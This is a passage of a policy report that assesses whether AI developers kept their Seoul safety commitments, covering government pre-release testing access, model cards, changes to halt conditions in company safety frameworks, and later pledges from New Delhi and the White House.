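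The next month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the reports in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), calling the UK AI Security Institute's difficulties "if accurate, a major concern". It asked the government to say which models the institute had tested, what the institute had found, whether any company had declined to make changes the institute asked for, and which companies, if any, had refused access. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the technology ministry did not reply when the magazine asked whether the institute had tested every model it was supposed to. The institute had said that month that it had tested one model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies, which is consistent with Politico's account.

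Access improved later in the year. In November and December 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, so "kept late" seems fair for those two companies. But the arrangement remained informal. The law firm Wiggin reported that the government was still working on access agreements with developers in January 2025, more than a year after Sunak had announced one.

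The UK AI Security Institute reported evaluating 16 models in its first year, and a minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the total had passed 30 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). These totals mix tests before release with tests of models that anyone could already use, so they are weak evidence of whether companies kept the Bletchley promise.

The government has declined to say whether the institute received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In response to a parliamentary question in January 2026, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government "does not give a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of unreleased models would interest competitors. But the institute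 depends on companies' goodwill, and if it named a company that refused access, it might lose access to that company's next model as well. The public therefore can't treat the government's silence as evidence that the companies gave access.

### American models and British testers in 2026

In April 2026, early access worked much as Sunak had described it. Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos, which it judged too good at hacking to release to the public. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, and published its findings within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Outsiders could compare this result with Anthropic's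 own account of the dangers.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports about Claude 3, or with Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

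Part of the explanation emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". The request applied to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

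The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change did not require the companies to resume sharing.

None of the six codes fits this episode well. Anthropic stopped providing early access for at least one model. In its announcement it said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Strictly, this is a quiet removal, because Anthropic did not say that it was departing from its earlier practice or why. But it seems harsh to blame a company for following its own government's wishes. The American position also doesn't contradict the Bletchley statement, which gave each government a role in testing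 models developed in its own country.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Britain could require testing before a company sold a model there, but it would find it harder to force an American company to hand over a model that the American government wanted to see first. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about the loss of expertise, because he thinks the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

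### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at Seoul to report publicly on its models. Gemini's head of product first defended this by telling TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken its promises both to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a short card about a month after the release.

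The dispute returned in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says the letter accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), is addressed to Demis Hassabis, the company's head, and relies mainly on clause VIII, which covers the role of outsiders in assessing models. The card contained no real detail about external testing, and Google had refused to tell journalists whether the British institute had seen the model. The lawmakers asked for a definite timetable for safety reports on future models.

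A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments," and said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the British institute. But an online discussion of the article, *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, points out that Google also told the magazine it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, though many readers would take the first to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

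Google can argue that it broke no clause of the Seoul text, which sets no date for a model card and requires companies to consider results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate". The argument that the release was experimental is weaker, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model could do so from the first day. A model card published a month later is also of little use to someone who might have objected to the launch.

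The critics have the better case on clause VIII. Google could have complied by writing one sentence, even if only to say that no government had tested the model before release. It took five months to provide that information, and did so only when a magazine asked. "Kept late" is the fairest code for both promises, although a stricter judge might say that a statement to a journalist isn't the public transparency Google had promised.

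The British government had no obvious way to make companies keep their commitments. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked how the government would make sure the Seoul signatories honoured theirs. She answered that it expected them "to stand by their agreements", and that the institute was discussing the frameworks with all major developers. In her reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she did not mention any consequence for a company that broke its commitments.

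Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, according to the parliamentary question of January 2026. The lawmakers' letter may have encouraged this, but the company had already given the institute early access to models in 2024. Its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro could simply have been a lapse during a hurried launch.

### The deadline xAI set itself

xAI's promise is the easiest to check, because it named a document and a date. When the company published its draft framework in February 2025, it undertook to release a final version within three months. The Midas Project, which was keeping count, noticed when the date passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came out on 20 August, 102 days late.

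The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in July, when the public could judge the release only against the tentative draft. But xAI did finish the framework and has kept working on it. Two later versions are the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December 2025, and the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June 2026.

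No summit took place near 10 May 2025, no other company had promised anything for that day, and few people outside the field would have known about the deadline. xAI had produced at least a draft around the Paris summit, when governments and competitors were watching. One company's record is weak evidence, but the national climate plans followed the same pattern.

### When a threshold changed a release

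The best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. After testing, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which was a threshold in its policy. It therefore gave Opus 4 tighter security for its weights and added filters to block dangerous requests about such weapons. It released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard. Anthropic treated the two models differently for the reason its policy gave, so the policy probably made a difference.

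OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as having reached the "high" level in its framework and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

Filters also block some legitimate scientists and need staff to maintain them, but these drawbacks are much smaller than those of a halt. Both companies had prepared the safeguards in advance and launched their products, so neither case tested whether a company would stop when its safeguards weren't good enough. Anthropic had also narrowed one of its security requirements eight days before it released Opus 4, which made the standard easier to meet.

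The Seoul pledge may have made it more awkward for the two companies to abandon their existing frameworks, though these releases provide no evidence of that.

Anthropic kept its finished Mythos model from the public and gave up the revenue a general release would have earned. This resembles a halt condition at work, but the company attributed the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, rather than to a threshold in its framework. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes restrict a dangerous product, but it gets no code because it is not evidence that a written promise made the company do so.

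Cases like this are becoming harder to interpret, because the US government now also influences who receives new models. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Anthropic's related model Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. It lifted those on Fable 5 in July. That month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company limits a release, outsiders have to find out whether it was following its framework, its own judgement or an official request.

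It is harder to tell whether companies followed the frameworks they wrote for the Paris deadline. A company doesn't have to act on a threshold until one of its models reaches it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere have rarely had the most capable model on the market. Meta's thresholds are even harder to trigger because they exempt dangers that a competitor's model already poses. These companies may have followed their frameworks without having to do anything difficult.

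Private testing also hides evidence of whether companies kept or broke their promises. A company can run a weak test, conclude that its model is safe and publish only the conclusion. Another might abandon a dangerous model halfway through training and never mention it, and so get no credit for keeping the hardest promise in the Seoul text.

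## How the promises were changed or removed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have weakened their promises to halt when they cannot make a model safe enough, and Meta probably has too. xAI had never promised to halt development. Anthropic made the biggest change, in February 2026, and explained it at length. Google DeepMind dropped its promise without listing the change.

In clause IV of the Seoul text, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They may change their approach as long as they publish and explain the change. On a lenient reading, a company can rewrite anything if it does so openly. On a strict reading, it can change how it keeps the promise, such as by running different tests, but it can't drop the promise. The strict reading fits the wording better, since only the companies' approaches "may evolve". The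 code "revised with reasons" follows the lenient reading, so a company can receive this code even if it has departed from what it signed.

### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's first policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The table shows the promise in each version listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026).

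| Version | Date | Main changes | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Kept |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Kept |
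| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Kept |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Depends on what rivals do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company | No change listed |
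| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | No change listed |

METR's *Published company policies* gives version 3.4 as the current one.

Anthropic explained most of the early changes well. With version 2.0 it disclosed four occasions when it had not met the full letter of its policy, including one set of tests that it finished three days after the three-month limit. Outsiders know about the late tests only because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic then doubled the limit. It said the short interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, which is plausible even though the change looks bad.

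In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for the fourth safety level before training models at the third. This was less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards, so the promise was about to matter. The policy's changelog records the decision and Anthropic's reason, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. But Anthropic's updates page describes only what the version added, such as the new thresholds, and does not mention the dropped promise.

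### What Anthropic replaced the pause with

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate top-level research, for example, it promises to keep central logs of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It recommends that every developer show that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

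Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
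| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise a delay in the most likely situation, where several companies have similar models and at least one of them is careless. It would have to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and report what it had done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve it. These are real obligations, but Anthropic could meet all of them and keep training.

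Anthropic describes the old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. This slightly exaggerates the change, because the old policy already had an exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. Anthropic previously had to stop unless that exception applied, whereas it can now continue unless one of two unusual situations arises.

Anthropic (2026) begins its explanation with the limits of its tests. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing those tests does not show that the models are dangerous, and by the time a proper laboratory trial ends, stronger models are available. Anthropic had hoped to take clear evidence to governments and other companies when a model crossed a threshold, but it was debatable whether a model had crossed one.

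Anthropic also blames governments' turn towards competitiveness and growth, and says the highest safeguards may be beyond any single company. It cites the research institute RAND, which considers its own top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its upper safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because few people would have noticed.

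Still, clause IV was meant for cases where adequate safeguards are impossible. The companies agreed at Seoul not to build a model if they could not apply adequate mitigations. Anthropic now says it might have to build the model anyway. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider it would no longer abide by the pause commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. On the strict reading of the Seoul text, this breaks with the promise, even though Anthropic was open about it.

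Anthropic might reply that the Seoul text lets each company base its thresholds on any "relevant risk factors", and that other companies' models are one such factor. This is partly right, but in version 3.0 Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. It therefore accepts that it might go ahead with a model it considers dangerous.

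On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it had concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below the threshold. The timing could suggest that Anthropic loosened the promise because it was about to become hard to keep. That is compatible with the company's own, more favorable explanation that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the levels where it could not comply.

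Parts of version 3.0 are stronger than what came before. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an independent reviewer must examine it and may publish criticism of Anthropic. Outsiders can check whether the reports and reviews appear, but they could never check whether Anthropic was keeping its promise to pause.

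Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals that it calls a "forcing function", and it will publicly grade its own progress. The goals are not hard commitments. By April it had met two of them: launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither was very demanding, but it was clear when each had been met. Anthropic replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

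### OpenAI's exception for rivals

In the December 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk after applying safeguards. It promised to release only models that scored medium or lower, and to stop developing any that still scored critical. In version 2, published on 15 April 2025, it promises not to deploy models with a high capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", as quoted by METR. Models with a critical capability also need safeguards during development. Both versions promise to withhold high-risk models until the risk is reduced, and both leave that decision to OpenAI.

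The important addition is an exception that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. According to evidence collected by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI can do this only if it publicly acknowledges the change, its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and the overall risk of severe harm does not increase.

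These conditions help somewhat, since the public acknowledgement would let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the exception. But the requirement to be "more protective than the competitor's" gets weaker whenever the competitor's safeguards do. If the worst company on the market has no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that requirement with very weak ones, though it would still have to argue that the overall risk had not risen.

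OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. The beta framework had four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI announced the change and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Those may work well against ordinary propaganda, but the framework no longer requires a halt no matter how persuasive a model is.

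By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. The two companies signed the same promise about severe risks but disagree about whether a very persuasive model could pose one. Neither position breaches the Seoul text, which lets each company choose which risks to cover.

OpenAI published its new framework with an explanation, so "revised with reasons" is the right code.

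### The sentence Google DeepMind dropped

Google DeepMind's promise to halt became weaker over three versions.

| Version | Date | If safeguards are not good enough | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add further protocols | Announcement |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Its response "may involve" putting them on hold | Announcement |
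| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | No sentence about putting anything on hold | Announcement, without a list of changes |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No release until a governance body accepts the remaining risk | A note added to the September announcement |

The original promise to pause, in Google DeepMind (2024), allowed the company to add protocols instead of halting, for example by running more precise tests. These protocols had to ensure that every dangerous model had suitable security and that the company did not deploy one without suitable safeguards.

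Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a threshold only after the "appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is effectively a halt condition, and arguably firmer than the wording in version 2.0. For development, by contrast, the company requires no safeguards against misuse. It does require adequate security for the model's weights, but it can meet this requirement by matching the security that other companies give to similar models.

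This may explain why METR still credited version 3.0 with halt conditions in December 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided its promise to pause. METR recorded whether a policy had conditions for halting, but the reviewers wanted a commitment to stop. The reviewers' judgment is right about pausing development but overstated about pausing release.

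A reasonable argument for the distinction is that a chatbot nobody outside the company can use will not help a terrorist. The argument fails for models that might steal their own weights or sabotage research. Google DeepMind partly accepts this, since it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses of such models inside the company, though not for further training.

Google DeepMind gave poor notice of its changes. In its September announcement, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities and would give more detail about its risk assessments, but Stelling and colleagues found no list of what had changed and why. In April the company added a note about its new lower thresholds to the same post. Version 3.1 was the first without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The lower thresholds and stronger security standard are improvements,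 but the company did not explain why it had removed its promise to pause development.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's original framework had one of the clearest promises in the field. METR quotes Meta as promising "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. But the threshold covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

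Meta replaced that framework in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a model now counts as high risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. It counts as critical if further development alone could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable the catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. This standard is tougher than the old one because a model can contribute substantially to an attack without uniquely enabling it. Meta also added the loss of human control to its list of risks.

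Even so, the institute's reviewers concluded that Meta had gone back on its commitment to pause. They do not quote the changed wording in the index's summary of findings, so this claim is harder to assess than their claims about Anthropic. They also object that Meta does not disclose some of its thresholds and gives its board no power over releases. The new framework may well be better for spotting a dangerous model but weaker on what Meta does after finding one.

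Meta announced the new framework publicly, which counts as notice if a company only has to tell people that there is a new document. A general announcement isn't enough if the company must also point out which promise became weaker and explain why. The Seoul text doesn't specify which is required.

xAI had less to remove. Its draft of February 2025 had no halt condition that METR recognised. The final version, in August, included a tentative one for deployment, the line about temporarily shutting down a system, and still nothing for development. So xAI strengthened its policy over this period, starting from a low base. The Future of Life Institute considers its thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects them to decisions about release.

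That judgement may be out of date. The institute lists xAI's latest framework as the one from August 2025, but xAI had issued another dated 31 December 2025, five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### The July 2026 index

The claim that the leading companies are retreating from their promises to pause comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

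It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, because the reviewers thought it was more detailed than the others and liked its outside reviews.

The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes to the pause, but makes no such recommendation to OpenAI or Meta. This fits the wording of the policies, where Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's changes are much easier to find.

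The main objection concerns the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, warned a United Nations conference about AI in the same week. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for regulation. The institute accepts that its experts' backgrounds shape their judgements. It also can't verify what companies tell it.

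This is a good reason to be careful with the grades, but it matters much less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a policy. The panel's outlook does show in how its members describe the change. Future of Life Institute quotes Russell as saying that the companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the policies goes that far. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do, and Google DeepMind's governance body has to accept the risk before a release.

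The index also overstates how firm the old promises were. Google DeepMind's promise always allowed an alternative to pausing, and Anthropic's included an exception for competitors.

Mistral, which came last in the index, objected to its whole approach. The company told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, and that published weights let customers add the safety controls they need. This objection has little to do with pausing. If anything, a company that publishes weights needs a halt condition more than the others, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

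### Does pausing alone achieve anything?

Anthropic defends changing its promise by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If the careful companies stop and the careless ones continue, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI's exception rests on a similar idea, and Google DeepMind writes that some of its safeguards are worth little to society unless everyone adopts them.

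As with the clauses about rivals in the first frameworks, the argument is reasonable for misuse but weaker when each model could cause a disaster by itself. Take two companies with invented numbers: the careful one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year and the careless one has a 3 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 3.97 per cent.

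If the careful company pauses, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it pushes the careless company's risk above 3.97 per cent, an increase of almost a third. That could happen if the careless company relied heavily on the other's safety research, or if it took over the other's customers and grew faster. It might also relax a little once its competitor had stopped. The whole argument depends on the size of this effect, which Anthropic does not estimate in its policy or its announcement.

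A company that pauses by delaying its next model can still sell its current ones and continue its safety research. It would fall behind eventually, but pausing for a few months is very different from leaving the industry. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic adopted the first framework alone, and it takes credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind following within months. If a company can influence its competitors by making a promise, it can presumably influence them by withdrawing one. But the reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining everyone's frameworks, and OpenAI had added its exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, while Google DeepMind had dropped its sentence five months before. Of the other three companies in the index's finding, only Meta may have weakened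 its promise to pause after that rewrite, and there is no evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted several companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop together under terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, so if every company sincerely holds this position, none of them will begin a pause even if they all want one. An agreement with verification would solve that, and Anthropic is right that a company can't produce one alone.

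### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic then did go first, in a small way. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

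Anthropic's framework probably did not require it to pause. Under the terms it adopted in February, Anthropic has to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models are demonstrably safe and it is not. Neither condition seems to have held in November 2026, when OpenAI and Google were close behind and there was no agreed way to show that any company's model was safe. Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it seems to have done so.

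No summit was near either. New Delhi had ended nine months earlier and Geneva was almost seven months away.

The pause on releases is the closest any company has publicly come to doing what clause IV describes. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were not good enough, stopped releasing models and said what would have to improve before it started again. It had withdrawn its promise to do this nine months earlier, so the pause evidently did not require a written halt condition. The old promise may still have helped by giving Anthropic years of practice at asking whether its safeguards were ready.

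Anthropic's pause is voluntary, which is a drawback for anyone outside the company. Anthropic can end it at any time, and would break no promise by starting pretraining in January with the security work unfinished.

The delay's estimated effect also supports part of Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, since it suggests that one company can do little to slow the whole field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is only 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, presumably because other developers carry on. The estimate measures only time, so it doesn't include any benefit from Anthropic using the six weeks to make its next system harder to steal.

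### The promise to halt at the twenty signatories

The codes below show only whether each company put a halt condition in its framework and left it there. The codes for companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are based on METR's December 2025 comparison. For nearly all the companies, it is impossible to check whether they would really stop.

| Company | What happened to the promise | Code |
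|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made it depend on competitors, February 2026 | Revised with reasons |
| OpenAI | Added an exception for competitors' releases, April 2025 | Revised with reasons |
| Google DeepMind | Dropped the hold on development, September 2025; still requires approval before release | Quietly removed |
| Meta | Replaced its framework, April 2026 | Revised with reasons if a general announcement is enough; otherwise quietly removed |
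| xAI | Added a tentative halt on deployment, August 2025; none on development | Kept late for deployment, never begun for development |
| G42, Microsoft | Included both halts by the Paris deadline | Kept on time |
| Amazon, Naver | Included a halt on deployment only | Kept on time for deployment, never begun for development |
| Magic | Included a halt on development only | Kept on time for development, never begun for deployment |
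| Nvidia | Credited with a halt on development by December 2025 | Kept late for development, never begun for deployment |
| Cohere | Published a framework with neither halt | Never begun |
| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Published no framework | Never begun |

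## Later pledges that set no due date

Three AI pledges from 2026 had no due date when companies agreed to them, so they help show how much the date in the Seoul pledge mattered. A company could hardly break the promises made at New Delhi in February or the principles published in London in December. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is more specific, and the government and the companies added due dates to it on 3 December.

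| Pledge | Document to publish | Due date | What outsiders could check | What was new for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety framework | The next summit | Whether the framework exists and has the promised elements | The framework, for most signatories |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Usage data, in no set form | None | Whether a company has published any | Little for Anthropic and OpenAI |
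| White House, September 2026 | None at first, a roadmap since December | None at first, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 since December | Whether the roadmap appears | External auditors, for most signatories |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | None | None | Almost nothing | Nothing definite |

This comparison can show how much a pledge without a due date tends to leave open. It can't isolate the effect of the date, because the pledges also differ in subject, signatories and political climate, and the newest is only days old.

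### Usage data and languages at New Delhi

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, the fourth day of the summit. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine of the thirteen signatories. Five of them, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, had signed at Seoul. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

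Vaishnaw gave no timetable for the commitments and named nobody to check on progress, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). He spoke for under three and a half minutes, introducing "two significant commitments" but listing four, three of them about testing in more languages. He called twelve executives to the stage and invited Prime Minister Narendra Modi to join them.

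The first promise, as described in Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), is to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI. For example, a company might report what share of its users' conversations concern programming without revealing what any one person typed. The Indian ministry's wording, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is looser. It says the companies will work together to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity, which a company could do by briefing a ministry in private.

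The second promise is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", meaning tests of whether a model works in different languages and local circumstances, especially in poorer countries. For example, a model that gives a farmer in Iowa sound advice about a crop disease may give advice about the wrong crop to a farmer in Maharashtra who asks in Marathi.

Fortune calls the two promises "safety commitments", which overstates how much the one about usage data has to do with safety. The promise about languages has something to do with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has tested less. Neither promise involves a threshold or a halt condition.

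Both pledges fail most of the test for a substantive commitment, because they name a kind of action but not how much of it a company must do, or when. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the initiative preserves "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". A company that publishes one chart, or adds one language to its tests, has arguably done what it promised. It can also run the language tests in private, which makes that promise impossible to check.

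Some flexibility is reasonable. A company that sells mainly to businesses may have contracts that limit how it can use its customers' data, and a start-up has far fewer users to study than Google. But policymakers can't combine figures that each company has calculated in its own way. The companies did not agree to standardised monitoring, which Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes as one of the main lessons of the summit.

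Some signatories were already doing what they pledged in New Delhi. Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which sorts anonymised conversations with its Claude models by occupation and task, in February 2025. OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September, and a set of test questions on Indian languages and culture in November. The New Delhi promises therefore changed little for these two companies. A new edition of the Economic Index would fulfil Anthropic's pledge, but Anthropic would probably have published it anyway. The pledge may still make it slightly more awkward for the company to stop.

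The Indian signatories, Sarvam and BharatGen, build models for Indian languages, so testing in those languages is part of their ordinary business, but publishing usage data could be new work for them. Each group of companies therefore promised at least one thing it already did.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. One of its two pages is signatures. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

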